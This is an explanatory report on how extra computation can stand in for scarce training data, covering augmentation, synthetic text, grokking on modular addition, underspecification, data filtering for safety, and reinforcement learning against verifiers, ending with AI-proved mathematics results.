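Masking tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on two versions of each passage, one intact and one with random tokens masked, and the model had to predict the next token in both. A large network can lower its training error by recognising details that come before a token in one particular document, and masking removes some of those details. Added to strong weight decay, masking lowered the error by about 0.006 for a network with 72 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. At 200 to 400 million tokens, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also report a rise of 10.2 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the score went from 45 to 55 per cent, and guessing gets 50.

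Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found much larger gains from altering the text during training. They trained a network with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens. Without alterations, its error was lowest after 16 passes through the text, at 4.015, and then rose steadily.

| Alteration | Lowest error |
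|---|---|
| None | 4.015 |
| Mask 15 per cent of the tokens | 3.910 |
| Read half of the passages backwards | 3.910 |
| Predict a token up to five places ahead, usually the next one | 3.870 |
| Replace 15 per cent of the tokens with random ones | 3.841 |
| Best combination of replacing, reversing and looking ahead | 3.805 |

Random replacement probably beats masking because the network first has to work out which tokens are wrong. But these runs used a weight decay of 0.033, a third of the usual setting and far below the values that Kim and colleagues found best. Masking lowered the error by 0.105 here but by at most about 0.03 in Xu and colleagues' strongly regularised networks, so altering the text and shrinking the weights seem to have largely the same effect. Multiplying the gains from the two papers would therefore probably overstate their combined benefit.

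The 2026 papers also disagree about whether larger networks help when text is short. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) trained networks on 10 million and 100 million words and found that standard ones often got worse beyond a certain size, which varied with the amount of text and the test. Sending the text through the same layers repeatedly improved the results at both amounts. This method uses more compute without adding weights that could store the training text. Kim and colleagues got their steady gains by retuning each network, so tuning may account for part of the difference. The amount of text may also matter, since they always used much more than 10 million words.

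Xu and colleagues agree with Kim and colleagues that larger networks help, and they add that network size affects the value of data. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for size to a term for data, so it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens helps a small network exactly as much as a large one. In their 20 combinations of network size and amount of text, the larger networks gained more, since a small network cannot absorb everything in even the smaller sample. They propose instead

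L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ),

in which the scarcer input dominates and ρ sets how sharply. Its typical miss was 0.008, compared with 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula. Among models that repeat their text, then, the excess in the table for one trillion tokens would not stay constant from row to row.

Pre-pretraining uses the spare compute to train the network on artificial sequences, such as strings of correctly nested brackets, before it sees any real text, in the hope that it will learn skills like keeping track of which brackets are still open. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested this on several European languages and found that it does not always help and that the size of the benefit varies widely. One network with 308 million parameters gained 12.9 per cent on Albanian and 5.9 per cent on English, and another run of the same set-up gained 7.9 per cent on English.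 The same compute could instead be used to repeat the real text, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that earlier work on the method had not explicitly compared the two at equal compute across both scarce and plentiful text. A gain over a model that reads its text once is therefore weak evidence for pre-pretraining.

### Scarce text mixed with plentiful text

Labs usually run out of particular kinds of text, such as good German or mathematics, while ordinary English remains plentiful. Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). In a typical run, the model trained repeatedly on a small collection of German web text, mixed with English text that was always new.

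In these mixtures, the model could usefully see the German text 15 to 20 times, well above the four passes that many people treat as a limit. The two results are compatible, because the fresh English keeps interrupting the memorisation of the German. The number of repeats is

r = h × (total training tokens)/(German tokens),

where h is the share of German in the mixture. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5 per cent for a network with 101 million parameters and 1.9 per cent for one with 539 million. The larger network trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares work out at roughly 20 repeats. Larger networks began to memorise sooner, but their lowest error was still better.

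Sedova and colleagues also tested whether it is better to repeat the best text or to accept slightly worse text. They ranked web pages by quality and trained on the top 1 per cent, 5 per cent and so on, mixed with unfiltered pages. After 30 billion training tokens, the error was 2.33 with the top 10 per cent and 2.80 with the top 1 per cent, which came to only 26 million tokens. Fang and colleagues, however, found that repeating strictly filtered text could work better. The amount of training may explain part of the difference, since in Sedova and colleagues' runs the top 5 per cent was ahead until about 5 billion training tokens and then fell behind.

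### Text that models write

Synthetic text is another way to turn compute into training data. A common method is to have a model rewrite a web page, for instance as questions and answers. A network trained on only one wording of a fact may fail to use the fact when it is worded differently, and training on several versions makes this less likely. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues in which generating more rewritten versions of documents lowered the error on real web text.

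Distillation can also work without any outside text. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble of eight networks, each with 300 million parameters, to generate text with no prompt. They trained a new network of 300 million parameters on this text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. Its error was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary network of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The new network therefore kept most of the ensemble's gain and took an eighth of the computation to run. Distilling a single network into another of the same size also worked, and the student did better than its teacher. Under Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, the student starts from different random weights, so it learns some patterns of its own in addition to its teacher's, like a small ensemble.

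These results seem to contradict a well-known warning from Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains on text generated by the one before. They called this degradation model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

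Random sampling alone can make rare cases disappear when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Suppose the taxi firm has 100 receipts, one of them for a trip over 8 km, and each model learns the proportions in its data perfectly and writes 100 new receipts for the next. The chance that the first model writes none for a long trip is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, and if that happens, later models will have no examples of long trips. If some do appear, they can still be lost in the next generation. The share of long trips drifts up and down until it reaches either 0 or 100 per cent. Because the expected share stays at 1 per cent, the drift ends at 0 in 99 cases out of 100. Real models also add errors of their own.

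If the original 100 receipts stay in every training set beside 100 generated ones, the share of long trips cannot fall below half a per cent, and it keeps returning towards 1 per cent. This is the main reason mixing works. In 2024 Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when synthetic text accumulated alongside the real text instead of replacing it. Kim and colleagues also mixed real and synthetic text, and stopped after one generation.

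Mixing real and synthetic data is not a complete solution. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed in the same year that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even a small share of synthetic data can keep the error above a minimum that no amount of further data removes. This minimum matters little to a model trained on too little text, because its error is still far higher. It could matter more to a leading model, which is probably much closer to the limit of what it can learn from its data.

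### The cost at the scale of leading models

Kim and colleagues measured a saving of 550 million tokens, about one-sixteenth of OpenWebText alone, but achieving it required much more compute. If each of their five networks passed over the text sixteen times, as their rule for ensembles implies, training took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 11,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP needed for one pass over the same 200 million tokens with a network of 10 million parameters, the size the Chinchilla rule recommends.

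Substituting compute for data becomes harder at larger scales. Leading models train on 15 trillion tokens or more, 75,000 times as much text as a 200-million-token experiment. If the networks grew in proportion, training compute would increase by the square of that factor, to about 7.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or some 1,500 times the largest pretraining runs today. Smaller ensembles would use less compute but save less data. Four passes over the same text use only four times as much compute as one and are worth nearly four times as much text, so a leading lab has enough compute to do this now.

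It is also unclear whether the savings would be as large at that scale. Kim and colleagues trained on up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the fivefold saving will persist, because the errors of all their recipes fall at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96. Xu and colleagues' formula, fitted to 100 to 400 million tokens from the same collection, has a floor of 0.31. A perfect predictor would typically give the actual next token a probability of about 15 per cent on Kim and colleagues' estimate and 73 per cent on Xu and colleagues'. Experiments this small evidently cannot show what happens with 10,000 times as much text.

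More compute helps when the examples determine more about the function than the learner has worked out, as in the lamp puzzle. This is why it saved data in these experiments. The savings show that a single pass over a text with the usual settings leaves much of the text unused. But a learner with only the taxi receipts for trips under 8 km could not find the surcharge even if it passed over them sixteen times, masked parts of them, reworded them and averaged ten networks.

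A model that rewrites a page sometimes adds a fact that the page left out, and that fact comes from the model's own training data. In Kim and colleagues' distillation experiment, the teachers were trained only on the same 200 million tokens as the student, so the gain came from using that text better. When a lab has a leading model rewrite its web pages, some of the gain may instead come from the trillions of tokens that the leading model was trained on.

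## Experiments on cases the training data leaves out

Many missing cases, unlike the taxi surcharge, can be worked out from the training data, as the fare for 10 km could when the tariff was a straight line. To find out which missing cases a network gets right, researchers leave some out of the training data on purpose and test the network on them.

### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock whose hours run from 0 to 112. On that clock, 50 hours after 100 o'clock is 37 o'clock, because 100 + 50 − 113 = 37. The complete function has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums, so a researcher can test a network on every one of them.

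In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer on 30 per cent of the table, about 3,830 sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 51 comes after 50. After about 1,400 passes over the training sums, it had memorised them all but still did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and named it grokking.

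Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights which rule the finished network uses. It converts each number into a rotation. At frequency 14, for example, the number *a* becomes 14*a*/113 of a full turn. One rotation followed by another gives the rotation for *a* + *b*, and whole turns change nothing, so the subtraction of 113 happens by itself. The network then scores each possible answer *c* by

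cos(2π × 14 × (*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which equals 1 only for the right answer. The closest wrong answers score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for five frequencies, each of which has different near misses. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, it did worse than chance. When they deleted all the others, it did slightly better than before.

Once the researchers knew the rule, they could look for it at earlier stages of training. It built up gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the error on unseen sums hardly changed. The memorised answers faded only after that. Weight decay seems to cause the change, because one rule for 3,830 sums needs smaller weights than 3,830 stored answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks only memorised.

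### Showing less of the table

The outcome depends strongly on how much of the table the network sees.

| Share of the table shown | Number of sums | Result in Nanda and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 20 per cent | 1,277 or 2,554 | Memorised, and had not generalised after 40,000 passes |
| 30 to 50 per cent | 3,831 to 6,385 | Memorised first and generalised later, sooner with more sums |
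| 60 per cent or more | 7,661 or more | Generalised without a delay |

Even the smallest of these samples contains enough information to fill in the whole table, if the learner already knows that each row and column stands for a position on a clock and that each answer is the sum of two positions. The learner then has 226 positions to find, and each sum links one row to one column. Moving all the rows forward and all the columns back by the same amount changes no answer, so 225 well-chosen sums determine the whole table. A random 10 per cent of the table almost certainly includes such a set. The network needed many times more sums because it also had to learn that the table works like a clock.

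The threshold also varies with the network and its settings. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a similar network on the same table. With 1,000 or 1,500 sums it never got half of the unseen sums right, but with 2,000 it eventually got them all. Nanda and colleagues' network had failed with 2,554. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that larger networks generalise from fewer sums. On a clock with 53 hours, Nanda and colleagues' network generalised only after they made the weight decay five times as strong. They suspect that such a small table is too easy to memorise.

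No fixed number of examples is enough, either. On a clock with 401 hours, 10 per cent of the table is about 16,000 sums, more than the entire table for 113 hours, but the network only memorised them. With 20 per cent it generalised at once. The 10 per cent run did not fail because each number appeared too rarely, since each appeared about 40 times in each position, compared with 34 in the successful run on the smaller clock.

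Which examples are missing can matter far more than how many. Suppose the training set for the 113-hour clock held every sum except the 225 that involve the number 77. It would cover 98 per cent of the table but contain no information about where 77 sits on the clock. The weights that represent 77 as an input would never receive a gradient, and weight decay would shrink them towards zero. The network's answers to those 225 sums would be no better than guesses, whereas the network trained on a scattered 30 per cent of the table got practically everything right. A learner with the clock rule built in would need just one example, such as 77 + 5 = 82, to place 77.

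Text has no such sharp threshold. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and accuracy rose from about 67 per cent with few reviews to about 80 per cent with many. On a larger set of business reviews, training on a tenth of the data lowered performance by only about 5 per cent. They also found that larger networks needed more film reviews, the opposite of the result for modular addition. The settings may partly explain this, since Kim and colleagues found that larger networks need stronger weight decay to benefit from their size.

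### Networks that agree on the test and disagree elsewhere

A network that has memorised its sums and one that has learned the rule fit the training data equally well, but testing them on unseen sums shows which is which. The usual test doesn't always reveal such differences. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a problem they call underspecification, in which training could produce many functions with equally good test scores, and arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights determine which one it produces.

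Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D individually. The three epidemics below all start out growing about 22 per cent a day, and the last column gives the peak that the model's equations imply.

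| Transmission rate β | Days infectious D | Early growth rate β − 1/D | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

Gradient descent settles on one such pair, depending on the value of D it starts from. A few case counts from later weeks would help identify the right pair, as would a medical study of how long patients stay infectious, but more counts from the same early weeks would not.

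D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 networks on ImageNet with identical data and settings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. All 50 scored within a fraction of a point of 75.9 per cent on the usual test. They then tested the networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs showing some of the same kinds of object in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the test with 30 larger networks first trained on 300 million other images.

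| | 50 networks trained on ImageNet alone | 30 networks pretrained on 300 million images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| How often two networks disagree, ImageNet photos of the classes in ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| How often two networks disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

More data and a larger network reduced the disagreement considerably, but two networks still disagreed more than twice as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary photos. The 30 larger networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the last stage of training, so networks trained separately from the start might have disagreed more.

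An engineer cannot solve this by picking the network with the best score on ordinary test data. When D'Amour and colleagues pixelated the ImageNet photos, accuracy varied between the 50 networks about twenty times as much as on the clean photos, and accuracy on the clean photos did not reliably predict which networks would do well on the pixelated ones. They found similar effects in medicine, where ten networks for detecting eye disease performed almost alike on images from familiar cameras but varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

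Underspecification is different from having a dataset that favours the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in that dataset, so every network trained on it would tend to use them. In an underspecified task, a network that behaves well on the new cases fits the data just as well as one that behaves badly, so better examples or a better inductive bias can favour the first network without reducing accuracy on the original test.

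Training examples therefore determine a network's behaviour mainly on inputs similar to them, and which inputs count as similar depends on the network. For a network that has found the rotation rule, all sums in clock arithmetic are similar, because the same rule solves them all. The image networks had no such rule connecting an upright chair with one lying on its side.

### How often a concept appears in the training data

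In practice, few cases are entirely missing from the training data or fully covered by it. Some things appear on the web millions of times and others hardly at all. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how this unevenness affects ten models that match images with captions and 24 that generate images from a description. People often describe such models as capable of "zero-shot" recognition, meaning that they recognise things without any training examples for the task. The researchers suspected that the pretraining data already contained such examples.

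The researchers collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly objects such as "goldfish", and counted how often each one appeared in five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and a separate image-tagging model found the object in the picture. They checked both because captions often describe something that isn't in the picture. In one dataset, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36 per cent of the pairs.

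Performance on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of times it appeared in the training data. For example, if a model recognises 40 per cent of the pictures of things it has seen 1,000 times and 50 per cent of those it has seen 10,000 times, it would need 100,000 examples of a thing to reach 60 per cent. The pattern appeared for every type of model and dataset in the study. In every dataset, more than two thirds of the concepts were very rare, and they were largely the same ones, so collecting more web pages of the same kind would help little with them.

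The researchers also built a test from the 290 rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 image-recognition models they tried scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, which suggests that a better model can learn more from a few examples.

These are correlations, and frequent concepts differ from rare ones in other ways. A dataset with many pictures of goldfish is also more likely to contain one that nearly matches a picture in the test. Udandarao and colleagues therefore tested a model trained after the 50 million images most similar to the tests had been deleted from a set of 200 million. Its scores were substantially lower, but the straight-line pattern remained. They found the same pattern in models trained on 30 million captioned artificial images, whose mix of concepts was very different from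 the web's.

Neither check rules out that rare things are inherently harder to recognise. People also find it difficult to tell a wormsnake from other small brown snakes, and it would remain difficult with as many pictures of wormsnakes as of goldfish. A direct test would retrain the model with a different number of wormsnake pictures and everything else unchanged. Without such a test, the slope of the line is a poor guide to how much extra data on one subject would help.

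### New combinations of familiar parts

Counting how often each concept appears also doesn't show which concepts appear together. A model that has seen many astronauts and many horses may never have seen an astronaut on a horse. The clock network could handle new combinations, since every unseen sum was a new pair of numbers that it had seen in other sums. In a well-known early test in 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into actions, but taught them "jump" only on its own. The networks almost always failed at "jump twice".

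Two studies from 2025 found much better results when the training data contained enough different combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt, Yassir Akram and Simon Schug trained standard networks on families of tasks assembled from reusable parts. Larger networks trained on more data learned to handle combinations missing from training, provided that the training tasks covered enough of the possible ones. Successful networks also represented the parts separately, so the parts of a task could be calculated from their neurons' activity with a simple formula.

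In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh varied the number of images separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in them. Adding images was not enough to make networks handle unseen combinations unless the images were also more varied. With enough combinations, networks came to represent an image as a sum of parts, such as one for its colour and one for its shape. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, but 19 well-chosen ones are then enough to determine all the parts, by the same arithmetic as for the rows and columns of the clock. Large pretrained image models did better than chance on unseen combinations but were not reliable, so they seem to have this structure only in part.

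These results weaken the argument that data must cover every situation. If a job consists of familiar steps in a new order, a model may need examples of only a small share of the possible orders. Those examples do not help when a part is missing from the data altogether, like the number 77 on the clock.

### Removing a subject on purpose

Researchers can learn more directly what a body of text contributes by training one model with it and one without it. Safety researchers have done this to keep dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

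In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they filtered out text about dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. To keep the number of tokens the same after filtering, they trained these models on some of the remaining text twice.

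The team tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. Guessing among the four options gets 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent. The team therefore also had the models rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives, and checked whether the right answer was rated most likely. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects or common sense.

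The knowledge was also hard to restore. Even after further training on 305 million tokens about the subject, filtered models had far less of this knowledge than models whose makers had tried to suppress it after training. If the removed documents were of average length, those tokens amount to less than 1 per cent of the text the filter removed, so training on more might well have restored more of the knowledge.

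But the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to draw answers from a scientific text, which the models could learn from other subjects. A gap in the training data may therefore matter much less when someone can put the missing information in the prompt.

Moonshot, a Beijing AI company, has since made a similar comparison with a model several hundred times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. As Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot had noticed that the model's ability to attack software rose during training, and traced this to security-related material in the later stages. Before publishing the weights, it removed that material from both the additional text training and the reinforcement learning, but kept the general coding tasks. It also trained a version with the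 material left in, and compared the two on an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, with the material removed | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. Yet the released model kept about 83 per cent of the improvement over K3. General programming seems to have supplied most of the skill, because finding a flaw in a program requires much of the same understanding as writing or repairing one.

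The comparison with K3 is less informative than the one between the two versions of K3.1 Pro. According to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site, K3.1 Pro is K3 with far more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. The 48-point gap between K3 and the released model therefore combines the effects of more compute, more tasks and better training methods, which the figures do not separate. The figures also do not show how thoroughly the security material was removed. Any that the filter missed would make general coding data look more useful than it is.

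The biology and hacking results differ so much partly because the tests measure different things. Many of the biology questions test particular facts, which nobody can deduce from unrelated text. An attack on a program combines steps that ordinary programmers also practise, so it is more like the unseen sums on the clock. Another difference is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the start of training, whereas Moonshot filtered only the later stages and started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks. A coding model trained from scratch without security material might lose much more than 9.5 points.

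## Training against an automatic check instead of examples

When Moonshot weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, it removed reinforcement-learning tasks as well as text from its training. A model learns such tasks from scores on its own attempts, so a lab may no longer need worked examples of a skill if it has a program that can score any number of attempts.

### What a computer can check

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Karpathy compared AI with the spread of computers in the 1980s. Back then, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he argues, a better predictor is whether a computer can verify the result. A model can practise a task if the task is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (each attempt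 can be scored automatically). Many jobs meet only some of these conditions.

| Task | New attempt possible | Attempts are cheap | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a program that has tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inventing a better way to train AI models | Yes | No | Yes, but noisy |
| Writing a living person's biography | Yes | Yes | No |
| Negotiating a merger | No | No | No |

Karpathy's 2017 essay advised teams to improve a program mainly by improving its dataset. The newer thesis changes that advice for teams with a good verifier, which is an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded. These teams can let the model generate its own training material. The essay treated goals like winning at Go as one way among others to specify a program, and the newer thesis makes them central. For tasks without a verifier, Karpathy thinks the model can only imitate examples or rely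 on skills learned elsewhere, which may happen to carry over. The 2017 argument still applies to those tasks.

Karpathy uses the thesis to explain why models are very good at mathematics and code but lag in work that needs strategy or common sense. In a later talk, *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he names two other possible causes. Labs build more training tasks for skills that are worth money, and they choose what goes into the pretraining text. For example, GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess reportedly came from added chess data. Strong performance in a checkable field therefore does not prove that training against the check caused it.

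An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly welcomes the thesis but warns that verification could be harder than training the models. It gives the example of the programmer Tim Bray, who found many errors in an AI-generated biography of himself that nobody else would have noticed. Each fact can be checked in principle, but only by asking Bray.

### One update on a coding task

Suppose a model has to write a function that computes the taxi fare: 3 euros, plus 2 euros per kilometre, plus 5 euros for trips over 8 km. Four unit tests check that the function returns 5, 7, 19 and 28 euros for trips of 1, 2, 8 and 10 km. The model answers the same prompt four times, and the answers differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it passes all four tests and 0 otherwise.

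| Attempt | How it handles the surcharge | Failed test | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds 5 euros if the trip is over 8 km | None | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Adds 5 euros if the trip is 8 km or more | 8 km | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Leaves it out | 10 km | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Adds 5 euros for each kilometre over 8 | 10 km | 0 | −0.25 |

The training program then changes each weight by

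learning rate × average of [(reward − average reward) × gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)].

This makes the first attempt more probable and the other three less so. Suppose a single weight *w* set the probability *p* = σ(*w*) that an attempt is right, where σ is the sigmoid. If *p* is 25 per cent, *w* is −1.10. The gradient is 1 − *p*, or 0.75, for a right attempt and −*p*, or −0.25, for a wrong one. The average weighted gradient is (0.75 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.25)/4, or 0.1875. With a learning rate of 1, *w* rises to −0.91 and the chance of a right answer rises to 29 per cent.

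If all four attempts fail or all four pass, every reward equals the average, so every difference is zero and the weights don't change. In the example with one weight, the expected change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when half the attempts succeed and zero when none or all do.

To deal with this, several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed at AI labs and at companies that build training tasks for the labs want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2 per cent, the chance of at least one success is only 8 per cent in four attempts, but 73 per cent in 64 and 92 per cent in 128.

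Reinforcement learning also gets little information from each attempt. An attempt can run to thousands of tokens, but a pass or fail result gives at most one bit, compared with about ten for an ImageNet label. The update raises the probability of every step in a successful attempt, including wasted ones. The useful steps stand out only when the updates are averaged over many attempts.

### Learning Go from the rules

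When a Go program plays against a copy of itself, every game has one winner and one loser, so half of the attempts succeed however weak or strong the program is. Self-play therefore keeps the difficulty at the level where the training signal is largest, without anyone adjusting it.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2017, started from random weights and the rules of Go. It improved by repeating four steps:

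1. The network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses these outputs to look ahead, with 1,600 simulations per move, and arrives at better move choices than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides of a game to the end in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the choices of the search and its estimate matches the actual result.

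Step 4 is ordinary learning from input-output pairs, but computation produced the pairs. After three days and 4.9 million games, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human experts' games. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. Although human games were plentiful, copying them taught the network to play like the people in them.

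AlphaZero then used nearly the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go. It played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. The method replaced human data with computation, but it needed far more games than a person does.

### Starting from human text

A language model with random weights could not learn the taxi task this way. If a correct function is 20 tokens long and the model chooses among 100,000 tokens, a random string is right about once in 10^100 attempts, so every reward would be zero. Pretraining on human text raises the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to start, so training against the verifier still depends on examples. Coding tasks also have no opponent that improves along with the model, so people have to supply tasks of suitable difficulty.

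Andrew Zhao and colleagues removed the second of these human contributions in *Absolute Zero* (2025). One model writes and solves its own puzzles about short Python programs. In each puzzle, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Python checks the answers by running the code. The model's reward for proposing a puzzle is 0 if every attempt fails, and otherwise 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so it gets no reward for proposing impossible or trivial puzzles. The process began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

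The experiment also measured transfer by testing the models on mathematics, which was missing from the training. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained 15.2 points on average, and a general model of the same size gained 10.9. Similar models that had practised on coding tasks supplied by people gained only 0.65 points. The content of the practice evidently matters a great deal, and a verifier does not ensure that a skill transfers to other subjects. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage, since the starting models had already trained on trillions of tokens.

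A higher score can also come from skills the model already had from pretraining. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) tested for this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the starting models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. Training had made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally, and had narrowed the variety of their answers. Researchers at Nvidia reported the opposite in *ProRL*, also from 2025. After longer training on a wider mix of tasks, their model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed on every attempt. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, so the length and variety of the training may matter more than either result.

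Evidence on leading models is less direct. Moonshot's released model kept most of its gain in hacking without training on security material, which suggests good transfer between closely related skills. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to produce but transfer less well to other abilities. Forethought also judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. If it stays limited, a lab trying to automate AI research might have to build separate tasks for most parts of that work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. The test does not show whether a lack of suitable training was the cause.

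### Proofs nobody had written

Mathematics meets all of Karpathy's conditions. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks every step of an argument and rejects it if any step does not follow. An attempt uses only computing time, and a failed one does no harm.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of these as full solutions, and that 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Only 78 are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many cases. Most are general proofs, and each took on average about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber's computing power.

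On 18 October OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, and Lean confirmed the proof the next day. Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991 that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The new proof covers every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a region can be if it contains a needle pointing in each direction. Mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case of that conjecture until 2025.

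In May 2026, an OpenAI model overturned a widely believed conjecture. The training data could not have contained the proof, because nobody had found it, but it may have contained all the ingredients. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematical work, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The tools were familiar, though apparently nobody had applied them in that area. Experts believed the conjecture, so they had been trying to prove it.

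The October results go further. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the key to the local smoothing proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Another result rules out Landau-Siegel zeros of functions that describe patterns in the prime numbers. Andrew Granville, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that he and others had spent decades trying to prove this. Within a month, other mathematicians, often with the help of AI, had shortened the proof, in one case to three pages using more elementary and classical methods. So the tools for at least one proof had long been available, but no one had put them together.

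A theorem follows from its axioms, so proving it requires no new observations. Computing power can therefore replace data here, as in the lamp puzzle, but it cannot reveal the taxi surcharge from receipts for short trips. The mathematics results are strong evidence that models can do more than repeat what is in their data, but they don't show much about jobs where the missing information is a fact about a customer, a machine or a company's habits.

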